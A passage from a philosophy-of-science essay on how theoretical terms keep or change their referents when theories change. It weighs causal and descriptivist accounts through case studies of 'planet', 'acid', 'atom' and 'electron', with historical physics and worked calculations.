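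Norton argues that a term's referent can change or stay fixed whether words refer by description or by causal connection. If a word refers to whatever fits a description, a new description would seem to bring a new referent, but in a sparse space a faulty description still fits one thing much better than anything else. If a word refers to whatever stood in the right causal relation to its introduction, the referent should stay fixed, but in a dense space pointing is not precise enough to pick it out. One can name the old city of Jerusalem with a wave of the hand because it has a wall around it. To name a new state, "Freedonia", in open country, one needs lines on a map or instructions for placing markers, and then it may be unclear whether a wobble in a line is part of the border or a slip of the pen.

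The same idea tells us when to trust a simplest mapping. Suppose that the errors in weighing the bag follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one gram. The evidence that a reading of 51 grams gives for ten coins over eleven is then

$$\frac{(55-51)^2-(51-50)^2}{2\ln 2}\approx 10.8 \text{ bits},$$

which means that the reading is about 1,800 times as probable if there are ten coins. A reading of 52 grams still favours ten, but only by 3.6 bits, or a factor of 12. If coins came in tenths, a reading of 51 grams would favour 10.2 coins over ten by 0.7 bits, which is hardly anything. The answer to rely on is the one whose nearest rival is much worse, and this depends both on how large the errors are and on how far apart the candidates lie. Likewise, if the second-best mapping costs only a few bits more than the best, the word may have had either referent, or nothing in its use may have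 settled the matter.

"Planet" is a case of this kind. Ptolemy and Copernicus both classified eight bodies: the sun, the moon, the earth and the five planets visible to the naked eye. Mapping Ptolemy's "planet" to Copernicus's leaves three exceptions, each of which takes 3 bits to pick out from the eight. If a word takes 10 bits, the total is 19. Mapping Ptolemy's "planet" to a two-word phrase such as "wandering light" takes 20 bits and leaves no exceptions. Ptolemy was wrong to call the sun a planet under the shorter mapping, but right under the longer one. A one-bit difference is far too small to decide between them, especially since "planet" comes from a Greek word for wanderer.

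"Impetus" also has two close candidates for its referent, momentum and kinetic energy. Feyerabend suggests observing a body's impetus by stopping the body in soft wax and looking at the effect. But the depth of the dent increases roughly with the square of the speed, so it is a better guide to kinetic energy than to momentum.

The difficulty is that we get the list of candidates from the successor theory. Norton's realist says that there is nothing close to temperature because our best theories contain nothing close to it. Kuhn would object that there is no way, independent of any theory, to say what is "really there", but we can see the problem without going that far. Ptolemy's followers could have said that the planets were as isolated as anything could be, since seven bodies wander among the stars and the rest keep their places. Newton's followers knew of only one mass. In both cases,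 people found a close rival only when they had a new theory. So a wide margin shows that the successor theory has no close second candidate, but a later theory might still supply one.

Sometimes the gaps show up in the measurements. Someone who weighed a thousand bags and found the weights bunched around multiples of five grams would have good reason to think the contents came in whole units, even without knowing what a coin was. Feyerabend would reply that nobody can read a measurement without a theory, just as nobody could tell from the movement of a voltmeter's needle alone that it indicates voltage. But the readings would bunch whatever one took them to measure. Such evidence can help with kinds, such as species or chemical elements, but it helps less with mass or temperature, where the rivals are whole quantities that may agree on every reading taken so far.

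## Reference fixed by causes, by descriptions, or by both

Even when the candidates for a word's referent lie far apart, something has to connect the word to one of them. Descriptivists think the description speakers attach to the word connects it to its referent, while causal theorists think the word's causal history does, whatever speakers believed. The two views often disagree about discarded theories, whose users were in contact with something real but described it partly wrongly.

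### Names for whatever fills the roles

A new theory often introduces several terms at once and explains each using the others, so it is hard to say what any one of them refers to without circularity. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, David Lewis (1970) avoids this by writing the whole theory as one sentence, $T[\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n]$, in which the τs are the new terms and we already understand the other words. He then replaces each new term with a variable to get $T[x_1,\dots,x_n]$. Any list of $n$ things that makes this formula true is a realization of the theory. If there is exactly one such list, the first new term names the first thing on it, the second names the second, and so on.

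Lewis mentions theories about hormones, and an invented one shows how the method works. Suppose physiologists propose that when the blood is short of salt, one gland releases hormone A, which makes another gland release hormone B, which makes the kidneys retain salt. Replacing the hormone names with variables gives "one gland releases $x$, which makes another gland release $y$", and so on. If exactly one pair of substances does all this, "A" names the first and "B" the second. This removes the circularity, because "gland", "salt" and "kidneys" were in use before the theory was proposed.

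Years later, biochemists find that two substances with known formulas play these roles and that nothing else does, so A is the first substance and B the second. Lewis argues that such identities can follow from the new theory and the old definitions, in which case scientists who accept the new theory have no choice about them. Many philosophers had thought instead that scientists add the identities as extra hypotheses, because doing so makes the whole body of theory simpler. The simplest mapping would presumably give the same pairs here, since those pairs leave no exceptions, but its simplicity would not be what made it correct.

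If nothing comes close to filling the roles, the terms name nothing, which is Lewis's verdict on "phlogiston". He says the same when two or more lists fill the roles equally well. If each gland turned out to release two substances with the same effects, "A" and "B" would name nothing. He defends this by saying that scientists can reasonably hope for a unique realization, and he suggests a test. If a theory's audience came to think that it had several realizations, their calling it false would support his account, and their calling it true would refute it. Lewis's rule is hard to reconcile with Field's view that "mass" stood for two quantities at once.

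Most superseded theories are strictly false, so nothing exactly fills the roles they describe. Lewis therefore lets a term name whatever comes nearest to filling its role, if it comes near enough. If hormone B turned out to act on the gut rather than the kidneys, physiologists would probably say they had been wrong about B, not that B didn't exist. But Lewis gives no measure of nearness, and any measure would have to weigh some errors against others, as the cost of a mapping does.

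The weights depend on which claims belong to the definition. Papineau uses "belief" to illustrate the difficulty. Stephen Stich and two colleagues argued in 1990 that if the brain contains no states with a certain internal causal structure, there are no beliefs. Stich later decided there was no fact of the matter, and Papineau agrees that the answer is indeterminate, though for a different reason.

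Scientists can write down a definition of Lewis's kind as soon as they have a theory, but they can't tell what satisfies it until they know more about what exists. It is also unclear which version of the theory supplies the definition once scientists revise it. Lewis considers both the original version and the current one but doesn't choose between them. If it is the original, a historian of physics may know more than a physicist about what "electron" means, while if it is the current one, meanings change constantly without anyone noticing.

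### Names for whatever was there

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed the causal theory in the 1970s. In this theory, someone introduces a word in the presence of a sample, as if to say "let us call that kind of thing gold", and others pick up the word and pass it on. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they need not remember where they got the word or know much about its referent, so people can refer to Cicero while knowing nothing about him and to Einstein while believing falsehoods about him. A word for a kind applies to everything with the same sort of internal structure as the samples, which for gold means having atomic number 79. Schloeder notes in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?* that Kripke allowed the original sample to contain a little fool's gold.

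Many philosophers took the causal theory of reference to be an answer to Kuhn, since it lets a word keep its extension when theories change. McDowell (2025) points out in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference* that Kuhn accepted parts of the causal theory in later essays.

On the causal theory, the mapping doesn't depend on the number of exceptions, so "gold" is paired with element 79 however many false things people once said about gold. In the star catalogue, by contrast, once the same mistake had been repeated often enough, it was simpler to give the word a broader meaning. On the causal theory, people who mistake fool's gold for gold a thousand times are wrong every time, unless they also start using fool's gold as a sample when teaching others the word. The theory also allows people to refer to gold centuries before anyone has heard of atomic numbers, though nobody can say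 which modern term to pair with theirs until there is a modern theory.

An unobservable thing can't serve as a sample, so speakers have to introduce its name through its effects, as "whatever causes this". Laudan objects that such a name could hardly fail to refer. For example, "phlogiston", as a name for whatever causes combustion, would refer to oxygen. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, adds that scientists could then refer to the world's fundamental constituents while being completely wrong about how those constituents behave.

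It is doubtful whether such an introduction even gives speakers a usable name. In *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, Hao adapts an example from Berent Enç. Smith finds his lettuces destroyed and decides to call whatever did it "Snowwhite". When he finds his teacup destroyed the next morning, he has no basis for saying whether Snowwhite did it, unless he has already inferred something about the culprit, perhaps from tooth marks or footprints.

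Hao argues that Putnam never held the purely causal view of terms for unobservable things. On Putnam's account, introducing such a term includes describing how the referent produces its effects. If the description is false, we should assume, by his "principle of the benefit of doubt", that speakers would have accepted a reasonable correction. Putnam thought this preserved the reference of Bohr's "electron" but not of "phlogiston", where the correction would be unreasonable. Hao thinks Putnam's account gives theory a role but lacks a criterion for reasonable corrections.

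The other standard objection applies even when there is a sample. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny call it the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". If I point to an echidna and name "that kind of animal", I am also pointing to a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate. Pointing doesn't determine whether the name applies only to echidnas or to all vertebrates.

Some causal theorists reply that facts about the sample itself determine which kind a term names. On a view that Schloeder attributes to Reinikainen, a sample has one "super-explanatory" property, which explains why its other noticeable properties occur together. Being a cat explains an animal's whiskers, hunting and cuteness, whereas being a mammal explains much less, so "cat" names cats rather than mammals. But if the animal is Siamese, being Siamese seems to explain everything that being a cat does, as well as the blue eyes and dark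 ears, yet people who first met cats in Siam did not necessarily name a breed. In any case, as Hao notes, recent defenders of the purely causal theory accept that theoretical terms need separate treatment.

### Samples, foils and acids

In 2000, P. Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher proposed repairing the causal theory by adding some description to it. In the version that Schloeder quotes, speakers associate a word with samples, foils (things they want to exclude) and a list of properties. Every sample has all the properties, and every foil lacks at least one. The word refers to whatever has the inner constitution that helps cause each property in each sample and is absent from all the foils.

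For gold, the properties might include being easy to hammer flat and to draw into wire. A nugget has these properties partly because it is made of atoms and is a metal. If copper is a foil, neither of these features can be the referent, since copper is also a metal made of atoms, but having atomic number 79 still can be. In the same way, a platypus among the foils would stop "echidna" from covering all monotremes. The repair also allows a word to refer to nothing, because speakers only conjecture that the samples share an inner constitution, and the samples may not.

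"Acid" is a harder case. Eighteenth-century chemists recognised acids by their solubility in water, sour taste and ability to turn litmus red. Antoine Lavoisier thought the ingredient they shared was oxygen. He was wrong, since hydrochloric acid contains none, but on Stanford and Kitcher's account this doesn't matter, because the word refers to whatever the shared constituent really is. Putnam thought these chemists had been talking about what modern chemists call proton donors, substances that give up hydrogen ions. Johannes Brønsted defined acids in this way in 1923. But in the same year the chemist Gilbert Lewis defined an acid as a substance that accepts a pair of electrons, a definition that includes some substances without hydrogen, such as boron trifluoride. According to *Acidity* (2022), both definitions are still standard, and pH, the usual laboratory measure, corresponds directly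 only to Brønsted's.

Suppose the samples are vinegar, sulphuric acid and hydrochloric acid, and the foils are potash and table salt. Each sample turns litmus red because it gives hydrogen ions to the dye. But a hydrogen ion attaches to the dye by accepting a share in a pair of electrons. Donating hydrogen ions and accepting electron pairs are therefore both among the causes of the colour in every sample, and to separate them we would need a sample or a foil that accepts electron pairs without giving up hydrogen ions. The result also depends on the list of properties. Sour taste and turning litmus red in water favour Brønsted's definition. Gilbert Lewis preferred a list that included rapid neutralization and the ability to speed up other reactions, which favours his own.

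So more than one inner constitution may fit Stanford and Kitcher's formula. The two mappings of "acid" should be about equally simple, at least if the data are what eighteenth-century chemists observed, and a near tie seems the right result here. *Acidity* traces the concept's lasting identity to the everyday idea of acidity rather than to either definition. Brigandt (2005), in *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change*, uses "homology", the biologists' term for the correspondence between structures such as a human arm and a bat's wing, to argue that causes and descriptions together don't give a satisfactory account of reference.

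Chemists could have listed their samples, foils and properties long before 1923, but they could not have said what the shared constituent was or known that there would be two.

### Psillos's three conditions

Psillos's account, causal descriptivism, is designed for unobservable things. In Rivat's reconstruction, a term in a theory refers to a thing if it meets three conditions:

1. **Causal link.** Speakers introduced or use the term to pick out the cause of certain observed phenomena, and the thing is a cause of them.
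2. **Satisfaction.** The thing satisfies the theory's core description of how that cause produces the phenomena.
3. **Tracking.** The core description captures the properties that make the thing the kind of thing it is, and the theory cannot explain the phenomena without them.

The causal link supplies a set of candidates, perhaps a large one. The core description removes those that don't fit it, and the tracking condition is supposed to leave only one. Rivat's example is "heaviness", which Galileo introduced as a term for what causes bodies to fall near the ground. Newton's gravitational force causes that fall and makes bodies speed up in the way Galileo described. But Galileo took heaviness to be an internal quality of bodies, and Newton's force is a relation between a body and the earth. On Psillos's account, then, "heaviness" does not refer to Newton's force.

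A mapping chosen in this way can differ from the simplest one, because an error about the core description outweighs any number of other errors. For example, Psillos's account would rule out the simple pairing of "impetus" with "momentum", because the core description of impetus is the false claim that it keeps a body moving.

It is difficult to decide what belongs in the core. If it contains too much, nothing will satisfy it after a change of theory, and if it contains too little, very different things will. Psillos later relaxed the third condition to require only stable properties that identify the referent, and trusted scientists to include enough of them but not too many. Rivat objects that the account still makes reference too easy in some cases, such as the ether, which Psillos identifies with the electromagnetic field, and too hard in others, such as gravity. Newton's gravity acts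 across empty space, while in general relativity gravitational effects come from the curvature of space-time and spread from place to place. The core descriptions conflict, yet near the earth we still seem justified in speaking of a force between massive bodies.

The tracking condition concerns what a theory needs, and scientists who hold the theory may be unable to judge this before a successor appears. They often find out later, perhaps from a new theory, that they could have made the same predictions without an assumption that had seemed indispensable. Iikawa and Sasaki, in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, accept that we have to wait, and let the relevant future theorists settle what a term refers to. We would then be unable to apply their account to a theory that scientists still hold.

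### Rivat's restriction to the tested range

Rivat wants an account that scientists can use while a theory is still current. He keeps Psillos's three-part structure but restricts it to the range of conditions where the theory makes accurate predictions. A term can refer only to something that one can specify within that range, and only descriptions that apply there help to fix its reference.

His example from atomic physics is Ernest Rutherford's discovery of the nucleus. Around 1910, Rutherford and his colleagues fired positively charged particles at thin metal foils and found that some bounced back. He inferred that each atom has a small, heavy, charged centre. The energy of the particles limits how large this centre can be. A particle with an energy of 5 million electronvolts, aimed straight at the centre of a gold atom, should stop about $4.5\times10^{-14}$ metres away. If it comes back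 as predicted, the charge lies within that distance, but the result doesn't show what the centre contains. On Rivat's account, "atomic nucleus" referred to something compact, massive and charged, and Rutherford's treatment of it as a point played no part in fixing the reference. The term also did not refer to individual neutrons, which his experiments could not distinguish.

Rivat borrows the restriction from effective theories, which physicists write so as to show where they are likely to fail. His simplest example is gravity. In modern notation, Galileo's law gives a falling body the constant acceleration $g$ at any height $z$. Suppose we do not know Newton's law but suspect that Galileo's fails at some great height $z_0$, the cut-off. We add every correction that the law's principles allow, with unknown coefficients:

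$$\frac{d^2z}{dt^2}=-g\left(1+a_1\frac{z}{z_0}+a_2\left(\frac{z}{z_0}\right)^2+\cdots\right), \qquad z\ll z_0.$$

Newton's law lets us check the result. The acceleration is $GM/r^2$, where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the mass of the earth and $r$ the distance from its centre. If $R$ is the earth's radius, then $r=R+z$, and

$$\frac{GM}{(R+z)^2}=\frac{GM}{R^2}\left(1-2\frac{z}{R}+3\left(\frac{z}{R}\right)^2-\cdots\right).$$

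So $g$ is $GM/R^2$, the cut-off is the radius of the earth, and the first two coefficients are −2 and 3. The first correction is about 3 parts in 100,000 at a height of 100 metres and 0.3 per cent at 10 kilometres. At a height equal to the earth's radius, the series no longer converges.

Physicists who don't know the next theory can still estimate the cut-off by assuming that the coefficients are not far from 1. If they found that bodies 10 kilometres up accelerate 0.31 per cent more slowly than at the ground, they would put the cut-off at about 3,200 kilometres. This is half the true value but good enough to show where not to trust the law.

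Newton's law has its cut-off at short distances instead. The acceleration $GM/r^2$ grows without limit as $r$ approaches zero, which suggests that the law fails somewhere on the way. The corrected version is

$$\frac{d^2r}{dt^2}=-\frac{GM}{r^2}\left(1+b_1\frac{r_0}{r}+b_2\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^2+\cdots\right), \qquad r\gg r_0.$$

In general relativity, $r_0 = 2GM/c^2$, where $c$ is the speed of light. This is about 9 millimetres, the radius to which one would have to compress the earth to make it a black hole. At the earth's surface, $r_0/r$ is about 1.4 parts in a billion. Each time the distance doubles, the first correction halves and the second falls to a quarter.

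Rivat's argument for stable reference depends on how these terms fade. Any new physics should affect gravity at large distances through the corrections, which become negligible there whatever the new physics is like, so the description of gravity at those distances should survive a change of theory. Rivat concludes that "gravity" in Newton's law refers to a relation between distant, slow-moving bodies of low density, whose strength is given by the first few terms of the series. A mapping into general relativity should then pair "gravity" with the effects of weak curvature on such bodies, not with curvature in general. Restricting the term in this way amounts to excluding exceptions from outside the tested range before comparing how simple the mappings are.

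The argument covers only the failures that the cut-off was designed to handle. The series for Newton's law allows for failure at short distances, but some physicists, hoping to explain the motions of galaxies without dark matter, have proposed that the law fails at very large distances. Rivat says that one may need further limits on speed and density, and concedes that no method can fully rule out a successor that discards the old theory.

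"Heaviness" is also an awkward case for Rivat. Galileo's description of it as an internal quality of a body looks incompatible with Newton's description of it as a relation between bodies, but Rivat replies that the two descriptions apply to different ranges. Close to the ground, if we ignore the earth, $GM/R^2$ is the same for every body and can be treated as a property of the body itself. This reply seems too lenient, because no measurement of falling bodies near the ground could show whether the cause was inside them. Rivat denies that "phlogiston" refers partly because its supporters had no independent way to test their detailed claims about what burning bodies gave off. If an untested claim about where a cause lies can count against "phlogiston", he needs to explain why it doesn't count against "heaviness".

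Hao raises a different problem, which is that a term can refer even when the theory behind it is accurate nowhere. She thinks that Joseph Priestley referred to oxygen when he called the gas in his jar "dephlogisticated air", though his explanation of the gas was completely wrong. She would replace Rivat's range of accuracy with instructions for the experiment, such as how to build the apparatus and what temperature to use it at, together with the causal properties that the referent shows under those conditions. Scientists know these instructions at the time, and the instructions still work after the theory is abandoned. They may include irrelevant details, such as that the laboratory was in the northern hemisphere, but Hao considers this harmless because the instructions help to fix the referent without becoming part of the word's meaning. A correct mapping would then pair Priestley's phrase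 with whatever his procedure produces, even if almost everything he said to explain it has to be listed as an exception.

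## "Atom" and "electron": words kept after their definitions were given up

If Hao is right, Priestley's phrase named a real gas although his explanation of it was wrong. "Atom" is a more extreme case, because the word comes from the Greek for "uncuttable" and scientists later gave up the belief that atoms can't be cut. Whether they were still talking about the same thing depends on whose use of "atom" we start from.

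### The philosophers' atom and the chemists' atom

Leucippus and Democritus proposed atoms in the fifth century BC to explain how things can change if nothing real ever comes into being or perishes. They held that atoms have no parts and last for ever, and that only their arrangement changes. More than two thousand years later, Isaac Newton wrote of solid, hard particles that no ordinary power could divide. Neither the Greeks nor Newton could weigh such a particle or say which kinds made up which substances.

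John Dalton connected the word "atom" with measurements in the first decade of the nineteenth century. In modern figures, 12 grams of carbon combine with 16 grams of oxygen to form carbon monoxide, and with 32 grams, exactly twice as much, to form carbon dioxide. Dalton explained such ratios by supposing that every element has atoms of a characteristic weight, and that an atom of carbon joins with one or two atoms of oxygen. On this account, an atom of oxygen is the smallest amount of oxygen that can enter into a compound. Chemists can work out its relative weight from the combining weights if they know how many atoms of each element the compound contains.

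Dalton believed that these atoms were indivisible, and he preferred "atom" to "particle" for that reason. But he also called the smallest particle of carbon dioxide a "compound atom", which could be divided, though the pieces would no longer be carbon dioxide. So he was already using the word for the smallest portion of a substance, whether or not it had parts.

Atoms turned out to be divisible, which refuted the philosophers' description of them. In *Cathode Rays* (1897), J. J. Thomson argued that atoms contain much smaller charged particles. Over the next twenty-odd years, physicists found that radioactive elements turn into other elements, that an atom has a nucleus, and that pieces can be knocked out of the nucleus. None of this changed the weights in which elements combine. Chemists did have to give up Dalton's belief that all atoms of an element weigh the same. A bottle of chlorine,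 for example, was still a sample of one element, but its atoms weigh about 35 or 37 units, and the 35.5 in the old tables was an average.

Papineau's list of assumptions calls atoms the smallest parts of matter separable by chemical means. This also needs a small repair, because chemical reactions often move electrons, which are smaller than atoms, from one atom to another. That is one reason some writers have proposed electrons as the referent of "phlogiston". "The smallest portion of an element" is a safer definition, because an electron taken from sodium is not specifically a portion of sodium.

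### Why the word stayed with the chemical unit

Scientists could have kept the definition of "atom" and reserved the word for whatever has no parts. They would then have said that the smallest portion of oxygen is a cluster of atoms. Thomson partly did this when he suggested that molecules near the negative terminal of his tube split "not into the ordinary chemical atoms, but into these primordial atoms", which he called corpuscles for short. He was adapting William Prout's old hypothesis that the atoms of every element are clusters of hydrogen atoms. Smith (1997), in *J. J. Thomson and The Electron*, quotes a trade journal of the time that described the proposal as "the divisibility of the chemical atom". Writers in 1897 evidently felt that "atom" alone was ambiguous.

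Chemists had good reasons to keep using "atom" for the chemical unit in their tables of weights, their formulas and the periodic table. None of these required atoms to be indivisible, and no one knew for certain what was indivisible. If "atom" had continued to mean something indivisible, physicists would have applied it to Thomson's corpuscle, then to the proton and neutron as well, and would have had to withdraw it from those two when they discovered quarks. An atom can also lose a part and remain an atom of the same element. *The Optimistic Meta-Induction and Ontological Continuity* (Nola, 2008) quotes the physicist George FitzGerald, who replied to Thomson in 1897 that electrons could pass from atom to atom without noticeably changing the atoms' characteristic properties.

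These reasons are partly practical, so Laporte might say that chemists were deciding something that earlier usage had left open. A rough comparison of how many bits different mappings need suggests otherwise. Suppose a chemist in 1890 has a table of 64 elements with their atomic weights, and believes that atoms have no parts, that they never change, and that all atoms of an element weigh the same. Suppose also that a word or a weight takes 10 bits, and that writing out a general belief that the mapping makes false takes 20. The modern table supplies the weights, so mapping the chemist's "atom" to the modern "atom" takes 10 bits for the word and 60 for the three false beliefs, or 70 in total.

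The rival mapping pairs "atom" with "particle without parts", which we can also count as 10 bits. This makes the belief that atoms have no parts true. But no such particle has a relative weight of 16 for oxygen or 35.5 for chlorine, so we have to write out all 64 weights separately, which brings the total to at least 650 bits. Each mistake in the old table would add 16 bits to the mapping to "atom": 6 to pick out the element and 10 for the weight. The chemist would have to be wrong about more than half the elements before the two mappings were equally long.

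The margin is smaller for Dalton himself. He took water to contain one atom of hydrogen for each atom of oxygen, and in 1808 he gave oxygen a weight of 7 instead of 16. Many of his errors came from wrong formulas like this one, so correcting the formulas can repair them. The correct formula for water doubles the 7 to 14, and the rest of the error comes from his weighing.

There is some evidence that chemists relied on atomic weights more than on indivisibility, which helps answer the objection that the weights decide the matter only because the comparison counts them as part of what chemists meant. Arabatzis notes in *Hidden entities and experimental practice* that many nineteenth-century scientists regarded atoms as dispensable fictions, a view they could hold while using atomic weights every day. Michael Faraday, in a passage that *Atomicity in Electricity* quotes, complained that it was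 "very easy to talk of atoms" but very difficult to form a clear idea of their nature. Yet he stated a law about them, that chemically equivalent atoms have equal quantities of electricity associated with them.

For Democritus, the same scoring gives a tie, since he gave no atomic weights that the modern table could supply. Mapping his "atom" to ours makes him wrong that atoms have no parts and never change, but right that they differ in size, for a total of 50 bits. Mapping it to "particle without parts" makes him right about parts but wrong about size, and also wrong about change, since physicists now think that even electrons can be created and destroyed. That total is also 50 bits. His word may have referred to neither, or to nothing. Lalande said that Perrin had settled an old philosophical question. Perrin did settle the question that chemists had been arguing over, but it is less clear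 that Democritus had asked the same one.

### Three names and one ratio

"Electron" has a more complicated history, because several physicists introduced the word, or another word for something similar, within a few years of each other. When an electric current breaks up a compound in solution, the same amount of electricity passes for each chemical bond that breaks, whatever the compound. The Irish physicist George Johnstone Stoney proposed this amount as a natural unit in 1874 and named the quantity the "electron" in 1891. In *Of the "Electron," or Atom of Electricity* (1894), he put it at $10^{-20}$ coulombs, about a sixteenth of the modern value. He thought this agreed well enough with another physicist's estimate, which was four times as large.

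The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz was meanwhile developing a theory in which all bodies contain small charged particles, which he called ions, and light comes from their vibrations. In September 1896 Pieter Zeeman, who worked in the same city, put asbestos soaked in salt solution into a flame between the poles of a magnet. Sodium in the flame gives off yellow light at two sharp wavelengths, and both spectral lines widened when Zeeman switched on the magnet. *On the Influence of Magnetism on the Nature of the Light* (1897) describes how he ruled out that the magnet had merely disturbed the flame. He looked at the light that sodium vapour absorbs inside a white-hot porcelain tube, turning the tube constantly to keep the vapour equally dense throughout, and the lines still widened.

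Lorentz worked out an explanation within days. Suppose that a particle of charge $e$ and mass $m$ vibrates about a fixed point, and that a force $-kx$ pulls it back when it is a distance $x$ away. A magnetic field of strength $H$ pushes the particle sideways as it moves. If the particle is circling around the direction of the field, the push makes it circle slightly faster one way round and slightly slower the other way. For a circular motion with angular frequency $\omega$,

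$$m\omega^2 = k \pm eH\omega, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \omega \approx \sqrt{\frac{k}{m}} \pm \frac{eH}{2m}.$$

Motion along the magnetic field does not change. A single spectral line should therefore spread into three frequencies, and the light at its two edges, seen along the field, should be circularly polarized in opposite directions. *The discovery of the electron* (Kox, 1997) reports that Zeeman confirmed the polarization on 23 November, after ten days of observing from the wrong direction.

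The widening also gives the ratio of charge to mass. If $T$ is the period of the vibration and $\Delta T$ is the change in it, the formula above implies

$$\frac{\Delta T}{T} = \frac{e}{m}\cdot\frac{HT}{4\pi}.$$

Zeeman's magnetic field of about $10^4$ units changed the period of yellow sodium light, which is about $2\times10^{-15}$ seconds, by about one part in 40,000. These values give an $e/m$ of about $1.6\times10^7$ electromagnetic units per gram, and Zeeman published a round figure of $10^7$. This was about a thousand times the ratio for a hydrogen ion in a solution. Kox reports that Lorentz at first called it "a bad thing", presumably because he had expected his ions to be the same as those in solutions.

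Thomson was working on cathode rays, which stream from the negative terminal of an evacuated tube and make the glass at the far end glow. Most German physicists thought that they were a disturbance in the ether, while he thought that they were charged particles. He measured their ratio of mass to charge in two ways. In one, he caught the rays in a metal cylinder and measured the charge $Q$ that they brought and the heat $W$ that they produced. He also measured how sharply a magnet bent their path. If $\rho$ is the radius of the path in a field $H$, then

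$$\frac{m}{e} = \frac{(H\rho)^2 Q}{2W}.$$

In one of Thomson's runs with air in the tube, $H\rho$ was 230 and $W/Q$ was $4.6\times10^{11}$, which gives a mass-to-charge ratio of $0.57\times10^{-7}$. In the other method, he adjusted an electric and a magnetic field until they deflected the rays by the same angle. The ratio did not depend on the gas in the tube or the metal of the terminal. The values below are inverted to match Zeeman's charge-to-mass ratio.

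| Measurement | $e/m$, in $10^7$ electromagnetic units per gram |
|---|---|
| Sodium light in a magnetic field, 1896 | about 1 |
| Cathode rays, charge and heat, April 1897 | 0.6 |
| Cathode rays, charge and heat, October 1897 | 1.0 to 3.1 |
| Cathode rays, electric and magnetic deflection, October 1897 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Hydrogen ion in solution | 0.001 |
| Electron, modern value | 1.76 |

The measurements for cathode rays differ by a factor of about five, which is poor agreement by modern standards. But the closest ratio of any particle already known was hundreds of times smaller. This resembles Norton's bag of coins, in which a bad scale is good enough because the possible answers lie far apart. Thomson pointed out the agreement with Zeeman's value in a lecture in April 1897, and Zeeman had already used the cathode-ray value in a letter to defend his own. Others had also measured the ratio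 for cathode rays, and Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms* notes that Thomson was not the first to announce a result.

A shared charge-to-mass ratio does not prove that the particles are the same, because something with twice the charge and twice the mass would have the same ratio. In October 1897 Thomson wrongly thought that the ratio was so large partly because a corpuscle carried much more charge than an ion in solution, which would have meant that it carried many of Stoney's electrons. Smith describes how Thomson's measurements of 1898 and 1899 showed that the particles that ultraviolet light drives out of metal had the same ratio as cathode rays and the same charge as a hydrogen ion, so a corpuscle carried one of Stoney's electrons.

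### A quantity and a thing

By then some physicists were already calling the corpuscle an electron. FitzGerald had proposed the name in May 1897, as part of a rival account in which cathode rays were free electrons and their mass came entirely from their electric charge. He had already suggested the word to the physicist Joseph Larmor, who used it in an 1894 paper. Larmor's electron was a kind of twist in the ether around an empty core, and he held that all matter consisted of such twists. Thomson avoided the word until about 1915. In *Aepinus Atomized* (1902), Lord Kelvin approved of Stoney's word but suggested "electrion" for an atom of negative electricity.

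Stoney's electron was an amount of electricity, while Thomson's corpuscle was a thing that carries that amount. An amount has no mass and cannot strike the end of a glass tube. Nola therefore thinks that later physicists reused Stoney's word for something else, much as two people can both be named John Smith. If that is right, the history of "electron" is less continuous than it appears, because the word's reference changed and physicists either did not notice or did not mind.

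Mapping an old word to the same word in a new theory can be a mistake. Stoney used "electron" for a unit of charge, which he estimated at $10^{-20}$ coulombs. His estimate makes no sense if we map his word to the modern "electron", even though that looks like the shortest possible rule. If we map it to "elementary charge", the modern name for the unit, the estimate is merely inaccurate. The old word for what we now call electrons was "corpuscle", which nobody uses any more.

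However, Stoney did not always write as if an electron were an amount. He thought that motions inside an atom cause its electrons "to be waved about in the luminiferous aether" and so produce the atom's spectrum. Zeeman mentions in a footnote that Stoney had given electrons elliptical orbits. Nola treats the orbits as an extra belief about the unit of charge, which played no part in fixing what the word named, but an amount cannot have an orbit. Stoney seems to have moved between an amount and its carrier without noticing, as people do with "dime", which is both ten cents and a coin. Physicists kept both uses for a long time, and at least one textbook of the 1920s still defined an electron as the elementary quantity of electricity, positive or negative.

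Nola separates what Thomson had established about "corpuscles" by experiment, such as their mass-to-charge ratio and its independence of the gas, from his speculations, such as that they are the only constituents of matter. If the experimental claims fix the reference, "corpuscle" refers to the electron. If all the speculations must also be true or nearly true, it refers to nothing, because atoms also contain nuclei. Nola thinks the word is ambiguous between these two readings. The simplest mapping would pair it with "electron" and list the speculations as exceptions. Thomson's later usage supports this mapping, because he kept using the name for the particles in his tubes after he gave up the idea that matter contains only corpuscles.

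Nola concludes that Larmor's "electron" named nothing, because nothing fits the description. This seems right for 1894, when Larmor had only a theory. After 1897 physicists could apply the word to cathode rays, and those who did were talking about the rays, whatever they thought about twists in the ether.

### From Bohr's orbits to the quantum electron

In Lorentz's theory, a charged particle emits light at the frequency at which it vibrates. In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed an atom in which electrons circle the nucleus without emitting light. The atom emits light only when an electron jumps from one permitted orbit to another, and the light's frequency is the energy difference between the orbits divided by Planck's constant $h$. So nothing in Bohr's atom fits the description Lorentz and Zeeman had used to pick out their particle, "whatever vibrates at the frequency of the light".

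Bohr nevertheless used other physicists' earlier laboratory measurements of the electron's charge, $e$, and charge-to-mass ratio, $e/m$, to calculate a constant that governs the frequencies of hydrogen's spectral lines. His formula, $2\pi^2me^4/h^3$, gave $3.1\times10^{15}$ per second, about 6 per cent below the observed value. The calculation made sense only if the electron in his atom was the particle they had measured.

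Lorentz's theory was wrong even about the lines that Zeeman first studied. A stronger magnet and a better instrument showed that the two yellow sodium lines split into four and six components, where the theory predicted three each. Physicists could explain this only after 1925, when Samuel Goudsmit and George Uhlenbeck proposed that the electron has spin, a fixed amount of angular momentum that does not come from moving around anything. Zeeman's ratio was still about right because the average shift is close to what Lorentz predicted.

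Physicists gave up the electron's other classical features soon afterwards. Louis de Broglie proposed in 1923 that electrons behave as waves, and in 1927 several physicists, including J. J. Thomson's son George, confirmed this by showing that crystals and thin foils diffract them. George Thomson wrote in *The septuagenarian electron* (1967) that the main ideas of 1897 had made up the concept for at least the next thirty years, roughly until his own experiments. In quantum mechanics, an electron generally has no exact position and velocity at the same time, so it does not follow an orbit.

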